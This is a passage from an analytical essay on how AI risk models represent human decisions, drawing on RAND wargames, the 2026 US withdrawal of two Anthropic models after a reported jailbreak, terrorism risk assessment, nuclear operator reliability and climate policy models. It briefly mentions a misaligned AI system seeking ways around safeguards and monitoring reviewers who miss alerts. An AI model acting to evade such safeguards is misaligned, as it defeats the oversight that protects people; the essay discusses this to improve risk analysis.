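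Estimating such probabilities from the players' choices would be a mistake. Players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. But players in the same room persuade one another, so the sample is four groups rather than 50 independent people. Even if a real group of officials had only a 50% chance of holding this view, four such groups would all hold it one time in 16. RAND also sought out policymakers with an interest in AI, so the groups were not a random sample.

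The game differs from a real crisis in ways that more runs would not fix. A player who recommends shutting down a large part of the economy does not have to face the companies, the courts or the voters. The designers also decided that the government would identify the culprit within a week, which might be the step most likely to fail in a real attack.

Games are better at testing whether an input matters. In a 2017 experiment that Military Times described in *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), the researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. He told every team that another country had shot down an American aircraft. Some teams heard that it was a drone, and three heard that it had carried a crew of four, all of whom died. All three teams that heard about the deaths approved retaliatory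 strikes, and one officer gave the deaths of American service members as the reason. Because teams were randomly assigned to the two versions, a consistent difference between the two groups would be evidence that the deaths affected the decision.

RAND could vary its scenario in the same way by telling half the groups that a company had reported the attack and the other half that an intelligence agency had. Smith and colleagues plan future runs in which players have better tools for attributing the attack. Assigning those tools at random would be a step toward this kind of experiment.

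### Counting past cases

Real decisions avoid the artificiality of a game, but a researcher has to decide which ones are comparable. That choice can change the numbers, as the US aviation regulator's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows. One of these aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and the regulator let the rest keep flying. Another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, and the regulator grounded them three days later, after China and many other countries had already done so. A researcher who counts crashes would record one grounding in two cases, while one who counts aircraft types would record one in one. Neither figure reflects that the second crash was a much stronger warning than the first because there had already been one crash.

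The same evidence can also lead to opposite decisions. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany closed its oldest reactors within days and decided to phase out the rest, while the United States kept its reactors running. Some pauses happen without an accident. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain genetic engineering experiments because of the possible dangers, and laboratories widely complied until safety guidelines were in place.

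The record could support almost any probability, depending on which of these cases most resembles AI. Aviation has a regulator with clear powers and accidents that nobody can hide. Genetic engineering in 1974 involved a small community of scientists with little money at stake. The MTAIR members listed the choice of reference class among the uncertainties about the model itself, which they wanted to represent separately from the uncertainties inside it.

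Historical records also leave out most of the failures to respond. Suppose a researcher finds 20 well-known warnings in an industry, and regulators acted on 10. If regulators also ignored 30 now-forgotten warnings that came to nothing, they acted on 20% of all warnings, not 50%. Those 30 matter because a regulator facing a new warning does not yet know whether it will come to nothing.

### The decisions of June 2026

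In June 2026 a US government decision provided some data on AI itself. On June 9 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw both.

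Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives an almost hourly account, based largely on unnamed sources. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and the government had not objected. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called too. On Friday officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

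The order used export controls, which let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company shares a technology with foreigners. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew the models from everyone, although the order did not tell it to.

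A formal model of the government's legal powers might easily have failed to predict this withdrawal. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary framework for advanced AI and disclaimed any power to require licences. On June 8, J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security that courts would quickly block mandatory permits unless the government found an existing law to support them or Congress passed a new one. Four days later the government used an existing law that, according to the vendor Digital Applied (2026), nobody had applied to a commercial AI model before. If a node had represented only whether the government could license AI models, its value would have been "no", and the formal model would have given the withdrawal a very low probability.

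People disagree about what the evidence showed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, released on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the jailbreak revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that several weaker models had found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the security executive Katie Moussouris, who had seen Amazon's report through Anthropic, also told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion. An administration official gave a different reason for the order, saying that Mythos had passed a capability level that other models had not reached. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously.

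These explanations imply different probability tables. If the jailbreak was decisive, the node needs an input for the severity of reported flaws. If capability was decisive, the government would probably intervene against the next equally capable model even if nobody found a flaw. If Anthropic's attitude was decisive, a more cooperative company might have kept its model on sale.

The restoration is no easier to interpret, because a new filter and new promises came together, and one case is not enough to tell which of them mattered. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and more help with testing. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it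 no longer needed a licence, as Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

OpenAI's case began on the day of that partial restoration. The company had shown the government its new GPT-5.6 models before launch, and at the government's request it first released them only to a small group of trusted partners. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Reports emerged on July 8 that the government had approved a broad launch.

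| Decision | Evidence | Legal power | Who chose | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak and calls from other companies | Export controls | The government restricted foreigners; Anthropic then shut out everyone | About a day after Amazon's call |
| Restoration, June 30 and July 1 | A review of Amazon's report and tests of the new filter | Removal of the licence requirement | The Commerce Department | 18 days from the order to its removal |
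| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI's preview of the models' capabilities | None used; the government made a request | OpenAI, at the government's request | 12 days until the reported approval of a broad launch |

A yes-or-no node for "the government pauses the system" would fit none of these well. The node would need states for a full withdrawal and a limited release, and a way to represent how long each lasts. Its inputs should include how far the model's abilities exceed those of its rivals, who reports a problem and to whom, and which existing laws the government might be able to use. The developer's response to a voluntary request needs its own node, because Anthropic refused one and OpenAI accepted one.

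The government's relationship with the company may belong there too. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Center is a critic of the administration, but a modeller cannot rule out that the same jailbreak in another company's model would have led only to a phone call.

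The Center also argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. If so, the two cases are not independent, and the model needs an arrow from the first to the second. A government that has shown it will use export controls may later get what it wants just by asking. A modeller who counted only formal orders would then see fewer interventions and conclude that the government had become less willing to intervene.

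It is tempting to turn these cases into a rate. A standard method starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k interventions in n opportunities, the estimate is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Counting the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as two interventions in two opportunities gives an estimated 75% chance of intervention, with a 95% range from 29% to 99%. But the government also knew in advance about the June 9 release of Fable 5 and let it go ahead. Including that decision makes it two interventions in three opportunities, and the estimate falls to 60%. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce what was in Amazon's report, and the government left both on sale. Including them as well makes it two in five, and the estimate falls to 43%.

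The range is wide but still too narrow, because the formula assumes independent cases with the same underlying rate. These two cases came from one administration within a few weeks, and one probably influenced the other. Both also concerned hackers misusing AI. A warning that an AI system was pursuing its own aims might reach different officials, and the developer might be the only party with the evidence.

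A forecast can be tested without a rate. On June 20, according to Digital Applied, prediction markets gave a 57% chance that Anthropic's models would be back by July 1. Fable 5 returned on July 1. A single forecast so close to even odds is almost no evidence of how well the markets predict governments, but a few dozen forecasts would begin to provide some.

Collecting these numbers requires knowing when the government had a decision to make. The government reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as still unknown. Outsiders may hear about models the government restricts, but they cannot count the ones it reviewed and let through.

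## What happened when other fields modelled human choices explicitly?

Other fields had to model human choices before AI researchers did. Bioterrorism analysts argued over whether to assign probabilities to attackers' decisions. Nuclear engineers estimated how often operators make mistakes, then compared the estimates with how real crews performed in simulators. Climate researchers built a model in which public opinion, policy and technology respond to one another.

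### Terrorists as random events

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk from 28 biological agents, including anthrax, that terrorists might release. It wanted to rank the agents to guide spending on biodefence. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment and told DHS not to base decisions on it until the faults in it had been corrected.

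The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes an event tree with 17 stages, which DHS built using a method borrowed from nuclear safety. In the tree, terrorists choose how often to attack, then one of eight kinds of target, then an agent, and then ways to acquire, produce, transport and release it. The authorities may stop them at several stages. The full tree has up to a billion paths, although many end early in a failed attack.

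Experts supplied probabilities for every stage, including those where terrorists or the US government made a choice. The probability of choosing an agent could depend on the target, but none of the probabilities for the terrorists' choices depended on how many people an attack would kill or what defences the government had bought. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the estimated deaths from an attack with it would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same.

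The committee's main objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The experts' numbers would make sense only if each expert had mentally worked through the terrorists' whole decision problem, and the committee saw no evidence that any had.

Write D(d, a) for the expected damage from attack a when the government has bought defence d. With fixed attack probabilities, the risk is an average. If terrorists see the defences and choose the most damaging attack, it is a maximum:

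$$R_{\text{fixed}}(d)=\sum_a P(a)\,D(d,a),\qquad R_{\text{adaptive}}(d)=\max_a D(d,a)$$

In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the review, Brown, Carlyle and Wood give a small example with invented damage figures. The table shows four of their defence plans and the option of buying nothing. To show the effect of fixed probabilities, suppose experts had given the three attacks probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%.

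| Defence | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Fixed probabilities | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Option 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Options 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.9 | 5 |

With fixed probabilities, option 1 looks both better and cheaper than option 2. Against an attacker who adapts, option 1 achieves nothing, because the attacker switches to attack 1. Brown and colleagues also let the government respond after an attack. That lowers the worst case to 9 for option 1 and 6.5 for option 2, so option 2 remains the better defence.

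### Which threat comes first

The ranking of threats can change for the same reason. Suppose experts think terrorists would use agent X 95% of the time and agent Y 5% of the time, and that an attack would kill 1,000 people with X and 8,000 with Y. In the event tree, X ranks first with 950 expected deaths per attack, compared with 400 for Y, and the total is 1,350. But terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible would choose Y, which raises the expected loss to 8,000 deaths.

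*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) models an attacker's actions as decisions instead of assigning them probabilities. The defender chooses defences, the attacker sees information about those defences and chooses an attack, and the defender then responds. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, Parnell says that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can produce a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk.

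Parnell and his co-authors still used ordinary probabilities to estimate what attackers can do, how vulnerable the targets are and how much harm would follow. These probabilities can change the attacker's choice. If attacks with X succeed nine times in ten and attacks with Y only one time in ten, X kills 900 people on average and Y 800, so the same terrorists would choose X.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* explains how DHS could convert its existing tree by turning every terrorist choice into a decision node and solving the tree for the choices that maximise expected damage. American actions would remain chance nodes, because the tree would now represent the terrorists' point of view. The committee also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists, as an inexpensive way to discover what planners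 have overlooked, though planners could not use it to work out how to divide a budget between defences.

Assuming that the attacker adapts is cautious. The committee said that its approach produces a conservative estimate of the risk and does not require anyone to predict what terrorists will do. If terrorists aim for something other than the most damage, the damage will be no greater than the model's maximum. But the assumption can lead a government to spend more and suffer more damage than it needed to. Suppose a group always uses attack 2 because it is the only one its members know how to carry out. A government that paid 3 for option 2 would suffer damage of 8, whereas option 1 would have cost 2 and limited the damage to 5.

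### The defence of event trees

In its technical reply, DHS (2008) accepted most of the committee's recommendations and said its 2008 assessment already included some of them, but it disputed the advice to discard the 2006 assessment. In the attachments to the reply, it complained that the criticism came close to rejecting event trees altogether.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) made the theoretical case for using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They argued that every probability depends on what the person giving it currently knows, whether it concerns terrorism, earthquakes or failing machinery. They therefore considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk.

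Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can assign a probability to an attacker's choice. But that probability may no longer hold once the government uses it to choose a defence, because terrorists, unlike earthquakes, may see the defence and react. To compare defences, the analyst needs P(a | d), a separate set of attack probabilities for each defence, but the DHS tree had only P(a).

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism*, applied event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, decision trees and game theory to the same invented problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating attackers' choices directly is a complex judgement, especially because attackers adapt. Models of an intelligent adversary, they found, help by breaking that judgement into parts,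 and also show how risk shifts when the defender acts. Parnell was not a neutral judge, since he had chaired the committee and built one of the alternatives. The comparison also had no record of real attacks to test which method was most accurate.

Later work combines the two approaches. In *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016), the defender chooses the best option, but the attacker's choice is a probability distribution that depends on what the defender chose. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) draws both parties' decisions in one diagram much like Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams.

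To apply the combination to the defence example, suppose the attacker adapts with probability q and otherwise follows the experts' fixed probabilities. The expected damage is 6.3 + 3.7q with option 1 and 7.4 + 0.6q with option 2, so option 2 does less damage when q is above about 35%. The government only needs to know whether q is above or below that threshold to choose between the options, even if it can't settle whether terrorists are random or strategic.

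The 2006 assessment also had faults unrelated to how it represented choices, and a tree with decision nodes could have had them too. Its formula for the number of successful attacks in a series was wrong. If each further attack has a 90% chance of success, the expected total is 10, but the formula gave 1.25 and a later correction gave 91. DHS also published only relative risks, scaled to add up to one, so a defence that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any published figure.

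For AI, the argument applies most directly to misuse. SaferAI's cyber risk models, for example, do not yet make the number of attackers depend on how often attacks succeed. A misaligned AI system might also look for ways around safeguards. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI system can discover and exploit failure modes nobody had identified, so engineers cannot calculate its failure rate from a fixed list of components. A regulator also reacts to what others do, as in the inspection game, although it does not seek the greatest damage.

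### Turning conditions into an error rate

Nuclear analysts usually study people who are trying to prevent an accident. They use methods known as human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that an operator will fail at a specific task, such as finding a leak and closing the right valve within 20 minutes.

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005, is one of the simpler versions. It separates diagnosis, which means working out what is wrong, from action. Under normal conditions, operators fail at diagnosis one time in 100 and at action one time in 1,000. The analyst rates eight conditions and multiplies the base rate by a factor for each. These are some of the factors for diagnosis:

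| Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 |
| High stress | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 |
| Little training or experience | 10 |
| Much training or experience | 0.5 |
| No written procedure | 50 |

A poorly trained crew under high stress has a 0.01 × 2 × 10, or 20%, chance of getting the diagnosis wrong. If it also has barely enough time, the product is 200%, which is impossible. When three or more conditions are bad, the method therefore uses

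$$p=\frac{p_0\,m}{p_0\,(m-1)+1}$$

where p₀ is the base rate and m is the product of the multipliers. Here p is 67%. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by m instead of the probability, so the answer never exceeds 100%.

The method also allows for one mistake making another more likely. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of misreading a situation, and a colleague who checks the work has the same chance when working alone. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the problem one time in 10,000. But they share instruments and training, and the colleague probably trusts the operator. When dependence is high, SPAR-H sets the colleague's chance of failing after the operator has failed at (1 + 0.01)/2, or 50.5%, so both miss the problem about one time in 200.

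In SPAR-H, an operator's error probability is a chance node whose inputs describe the crew's working conditions. A manager could change some of these conditions, but the method doesn't explain why a crew is badly trained or short of time.

### The organisation behind the operator

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Dean Murphy developed the system-action-management method, or SAM, to answer that question. In *The SAM Framework* (1996), they describe three layers. The analyst first models how the physical system can fail, then identifies the human actions that affect those failures, and finally links the actions to management policies such as pay, training, hiring and deadlines. If management policy is k and the possible actions are i, the probability of failure is

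$$P(F\mid k)=\sum_i P(F\mid i)\,P(i\mid k)$$

Suppose maintenance workers rush 20% of jobs under a tight schedule and 5% under a relaxed one. A rushed job leads to a failure one time in 1,000 and a careful job one time in 10,000. The failure rate is then 2.8 in 10,000 jobs under the tight schedule and 1.45 in 10,000 under the relaxed one. The relaxed schedule nearly halves the risk without any change to the equipment.

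Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three ways to model what a worker intends to do. A rational worker chooses the action with the best expected result given his or her own aims and information. A worker with bounded rationality settles for an action that seems good enough, and a rule-following worker does what the rules prescribe in that situation. The analyst then separately estimates whether the worker succeeds in carrying out that intention. All three models produce probabilities, because managers cannot be sure what workers want or know. In influence-diagram terms, the management policy is a decision node and the workers' behaviour is a chance node.

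Paté-Cornell had already used this approach with Paul Fischbeck in the early 1990s to study the heat-resistant tiles on the space shuttle. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors could concentrate on those. They also traced bad maintenance to organisational causes, including time pressure and pay low enough that experienced tile technicians moved to other jobs.

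One of the hazards they identified was insulation falling from the shuttle's fuel tank. In 2003 a piece of insulation broke through the heat shield on the wing of the shuttle Columbia, hitting a carbon panel rather than a tile, and all seven astronauts died. The accident supports their choice of hazards, but a single accident is very weak evidence of whether their probabilities were right.

A modeller could apply SAM's three layers to an AI laboratory. The system might be a model that can fail dangerously, the action might be an engineer skipping a safety test, and the management policy might be a bonus for launching on time.

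### Predictions and real crews

Human reliability analysis (HRA) has a large advantage over the terrorism models because researchers can watch people do the tasks. In the International HRA Empirical Study, 14 crews of licensed operators dealt with simulated accidents at the Halden reactor project in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts had used a range of methods to predict the crews' performance without seeing the results.

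In one accident scenario, a tube ruptured in a steam generator, and crews had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. When the instruments showed the problem clearly, only one of the 14 crews took too long. In a harder version, a break in a steam line hid the rupture and the usual radiation signals were missing, and seven of the 14 crews took too long. Although the task was the same in both versions, a single probability for "operators isolate the generator" would have been badly wrong for at least one of them.

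The analysts often disagreed, and their estimates for a single task could differ by a factor of 100. Some of the variation came from using different methods, so a follow-up study in the United States had several teams apply the same method to the same tasks. Their estimates still differed by more than a factor of ten for some tasks, largely because the teams disagreed about what the crew would find difficult. A formula for combining stress, time and training cannot remove that disagreement, because analysts must first judge how stressful the situation is.

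The results could test the analysts' ranking of tasks much better than their exact probabilities. Seven failures in 14 attempts are consistent with a true failure rate from 23% to 77%. If no crew fails in 14 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 19%, by the usual 95% standard. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Simulator crews also know that something is about to go wrong, unlike operators on an ordinary night shift.

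### Climate policy inside the model

Climate modellers traditionally chose an emissions scenario and calculated the warming it would cause. After 2000, they argued over whether to assign probabilities to such scenarios. In *Determinants of Emissions Pathways in the Coupled Climate–Social System*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) instead made climate policy an output of the model.

In the model, people support climate policy, oppose it or are neutral, and they mostly influence those who already agree with them. Unusual weather can change their minds, but as they get used to a warmer climate, they stop finding its weather unusual. Governments respond to public opinion, with some resistance to change. Once a policy exists, it can make clean technology cheaper through wider use, shift public opinion again and create groups with an interest in keeping or removing it. Emissions then affect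 the temperature, which affects the weather people notice.

Such feedback can make small differences have large effects. In a much simpler example, suppose a government strengthens its policy each year if at least 55% of voters support it. Each new measure raises support by 2 percentage points, and support falls by 1 point in a year without one. Policy then gets stronger every year in a country that starts at 56% support, but never in a country that starts at 54%. Moore and colleagues found tipping points in their model too, especially where individual behaviour, communities and national politics were connected.

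They could not measure how strong many of these connections were, so they gave each a range of possible values. They then favoured combinations of values that reproduced survey data on public opinion and the recent history of carbon prices. This ruled out some combinations but left many possible.

Moore and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times with different parameter values. The runs fell into five groups, with average warming by 2100 ranging from 1.8°C to 3.6°C above the 1880–1910 level. Nearly half the runs were in the group that averaged 2.3°C, and just over a quarter in the group that averaged 1.8°C. The variables that best explained the differences were how people perceive climate change, how responsive political institutions are, and how cheap and effective the technology for cutting emissions becomes.

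These shares can be read as a forecast, with a nearly 50% chance of the 2.3°C group, only if the ranges Moore and colleagues started with represent what is known about politics and technology. If they had allowed for less responsive governments, more of the runs would have ended in the hotter groups. Their data also come from a few years of mostly modest policies, which is weak evidence about how governments would behave after decades of warming.

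The list of important variables is probably more useful than the shares, though it too depends on the ranges the modellers chose, because a variable that is allowed to change very little cannot explain much of the variation. In a similar model for AI, incidents might change public opinion and opinion might lead to regulation, but the modellers would have an even shorter record to check it against.

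### Choices that can be tested

The three fields differ most in how often the choice they model occurs.

| Field | Choice | Source of the numbers | Check against behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | Which agent and target to attack | Experts, or an assumed aim | Very few attacks |
| Nuclear safety | Whether a crew completes a task in time | Base rates adjusted for conditions | Crews in simulators |
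| Climate | How strongly governments respond to opinion | Ranges narrowed with past data | A few years of policy |

Researchers can have a nuclear crew repeat a task in a simulator with different instruments and see what changes, but they cannot rerun a government's response to the next century of warming or watch a representative sample of terrorists choose a weapon. Adding decision nodes or feedback to a model of those choices can make its assumptions more sensible, but the observations needed to test them are still missing.

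Some human steps in AI risk are more like the nuclear tasks. If a laboratory employs reviewers to check alerts about its AI systems, researchers could plant 300 realistic fake alerts among the real ones and count how many the reviewers miss. If they miss 15, the observed miss rate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%. The laboratory could then repeat the test with tired reviewers, or with twice as many alerts per shift, to find out which conditions change the miss rate. Using the nuclear multipliers instead would be much riskier, because they were derived from a different kind of work.

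After a reviewer raises the alarm, the laboratory's directors might then have to decide whether to withdraw a profitable system. They may face that choice only once, with competitors and investors watching, and a drill would not put their money at stake. If the reviewers catch 95% of real problems and the chance that the directors act is somewhere between 20% and 80%, the chance of a successful response is between 19% and 76%. Perfect reviewers would only change that range to 20–80%.

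## What does the added detail cost?

A chance node needs a probability for every combination of its inputs. If a regulator's decision to pause is a yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no inputs, the modeller has to supply $2^k$ probabilities. That is 4 probabilities for two inputs, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. At two minutes per probability, an expert would take about 34 hours to fill in the table for ten inputs. If each of those ten inputs had three states, the table would need 59,049 probabilities.

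Past decisions cannot fill much of such a table. The US government's decisions about AI models in June 2026 provide only a handful of cases, so most rows of even a 32-row table would describe situations no government has faced.

### Shortcuts for large tables

A noisy-OR table gives each input its own chance of triggering the response. The response fails to occur only if every trigger fails:

$$P(\text{pause})=1-(1-q_0)\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-q_i)$$

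Here $q_i$ is the chance that input i triggers a pause by itself, and $q_0$ is the chance that a cause outside the model triggers one. With ten inputs, the model needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. Suppose a public accident triggers a pause 40% of the time, an engineer's complaint triggers one 20% of the time, and $q_0$ is zero. If both occur, the chance of a pause is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%.

The formula assumes that the triggers work independently, that each can cause a pause without the others, and that no input makes a pause less likely. Accidents and complaints might fit these assumptions, but legal powers do not, because a regulator needs both the power to act and evidence that gives it a reason to. Industry lobbying doesn't fit either, because it lowers the chance of a pause.

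A modeller can also group inputs. Suppose a pause depends on three possible sources of warning, on legal powers and on lobbying. The full table has 32 rows. If the three sources instead feed a new node for whether the regulator receives a credible warning, the new node and the pause node need only 8 rows each. This grouping assumes that the source of a warning makes no difference once the regulator has it. That assumption might have been wrong in June 2026, when the report about Anthropic's model came from one of the company's own investors.

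Another shortcut, adapted from the nuclear formula for operator error, is to have each input multiply the odds of a response by a fixed factor. Ten inputs again need only 11 numbers, but each factor has to be the same whatever the other inputs are. That assumption may not hold. For example, extra staff might help a regulator a great deal when a warning is ambiguous but hardly at all when it is obvious.

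### Numbers that rise and fall together

The probabilities in the tables are uncertain, and errors in them may be correlated. Among n uncertain parameters there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five to ten raises the number of possible correlations from 10 to 45. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see this as a strong practical reason to keep models small. They also warn that the extra parameters needed to represent dependence may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

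Events can be correlated too. Suppose a dangerous system stops only if regulators in two countries both act, and each has a 50% chance of acting. If their decisions have correlation ρ, the chance that both act is

$$0.25+0.25\,\rho$$

An analyst who thinks ρ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 has to report a range from 25% to 45%. Leaving out the correlation gives a more satisfying single figure of 25%, but it amounts to setting ρ to zero, which hides the uncertainty without adding any information.

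Modeling a shared cause can require fewer numbers than specifying a full set of correlations. If the quality of institutions is either good or bad and influences ten yes-or-no events, the model needs two probabilities for each event and one for the institutions, or 21 in all. This works only if the events have no other important cause in common.

### When a failure changes the rules

An AI failure may lead a government to regulate, and regulation may prevent later failures. A Bayesian network cannot contain this kind of loop, because multiplying its tables would no longer give valid probabilities.

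Suppose the chance of a failure is 10% with regulation and 50% without it, while the chance of regulation is 80% if there is a failure and 20% if there is none.

| | Regulation | No regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| No failure | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |

The four outcomes cover every possibility, but their probabilities add up to only 76%.

A time-sliced network avoids the loop by having this year's failure affect next year's regulation. If there is no regulation in the first year, the chance of a failure is 50% that year, then 30%, 35% and 34% in the next three. The chance rises in the third year because a failure is less likely in the second, so the government has less reason to regulate.

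This small example can use the same four probabilities every year, but a model of AI probably cannot, since both the systems and the laws are changing quickly. Setting them separately for each of ten years would take 40 numbers. With yearly slices, the model can never show the government responding to a failure within the same year, but weekly slices over ten years would require about 520 copies of each node. The US aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, so a realistic model of a regulator may need inputs from several earlier slices, which would add still more probabilities.

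Simulation can represent loops without a table for every combination. In an agent-based model, the programmer gives each company and regulator rules for reacting to the others, then runs the model many times. Somebody still has to estimate the numbers in the rules, and it can be hard to work out which rule produced a given result. Rare outcomes also take many runs. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe to within about 20% takes roughly 100,000 runs.

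Jackson and colleagues describe the simpler alternative of keeping the model static and revising it often. They suggest revising it on fixed dates and also when the evidence changes, such as when a developer releases a much more capable system. Participants in their workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. Control-loop diagrams such as those of STPA can also show feedback, but without probabilities.

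### Do more steps lower the estimate?

Long chains of probabilities are also distorted by the habits of the people who estimate them. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists several causes of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, including a preference for moderate probabilities as well as the failure to update on earlier steps. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step cannot give a six-step event more than 53%, a ten-step event more than 35% or a twenty-step event more than 12%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

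Warnings about overconfidence may make this worse. In late March 2016, prediction markets implied about an 80% chance that Donald Trump would win enough delegates for the nomination and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Arbital points out that such figures would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

Carlsmith accepts that his six premises are open to these biases and that catastrophe could occur even if some of them are false, for example if a developer released a dangerous system by accident. He therefore regards his original estimate of 5% as a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points. But he replies that short arguments can hide conditions, and that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. He considered his own three-premise version a weak check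 because he was used to thinking in six premises.

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that superforecasters who judged the same premises gave an overall probability of 1% that all six are true, while multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%. The gap is some evidence of the bias Yudkowsky described, but multiplying medians can produce a similar gap even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters give two premises 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but two of the three forecasters put the probability that both premises are true at 9%.

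Adding steps can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on whether the modeller breaks down the pause or the failure to pause. In the earlier example of one regulator, the risk was 10% minus 7 percentage points times the chance that the regulator pauses a dangerous system. Suppose one modeller thinks a pause requires five things: a test finds the fault, an engineer reports it, the regulator believes the report, the law permits an order, and the developer obeys. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of a pause is 33% and the risk is 7.7%. Another modeller lists five institutions that could each order an effective pause, and gives each a 20% chance of doing so independently. The chance that at least one acts is 67%, so the risk is 5.3%, which is lower than the first modeller's estimate even though this modeller has much less confidence in each institution than the first has in each step.

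*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that lists of alternatives have the same problem, because slight overestimates add up when there are many routes to an event. If ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance and a forecaster gives each 5%, the total is 50% instead of 20%. Pessimists can also commit the original multiple-stage fallacy. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one character argues that once humans can no longer correct an AI system, too many things change for them all to go well, and the other asks whether this is the same mistake. If 24 things must go right and each independently has a 90% chance, the chance that all do is 8%. A common cause, such as a generally competent developer, would make that chance higher.

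Some steps do belong in the chain. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, noticed that big institutions almost never carried out an announced intention within the next three months. A model that counts a government's announcement of a pause as the pause itself would therefore overestimate the response. Adding a step for carrying out the pause lowers the estimated chance of a response because the government may not follow through, not because the chain is longer.

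### Narrow questions or one broad question

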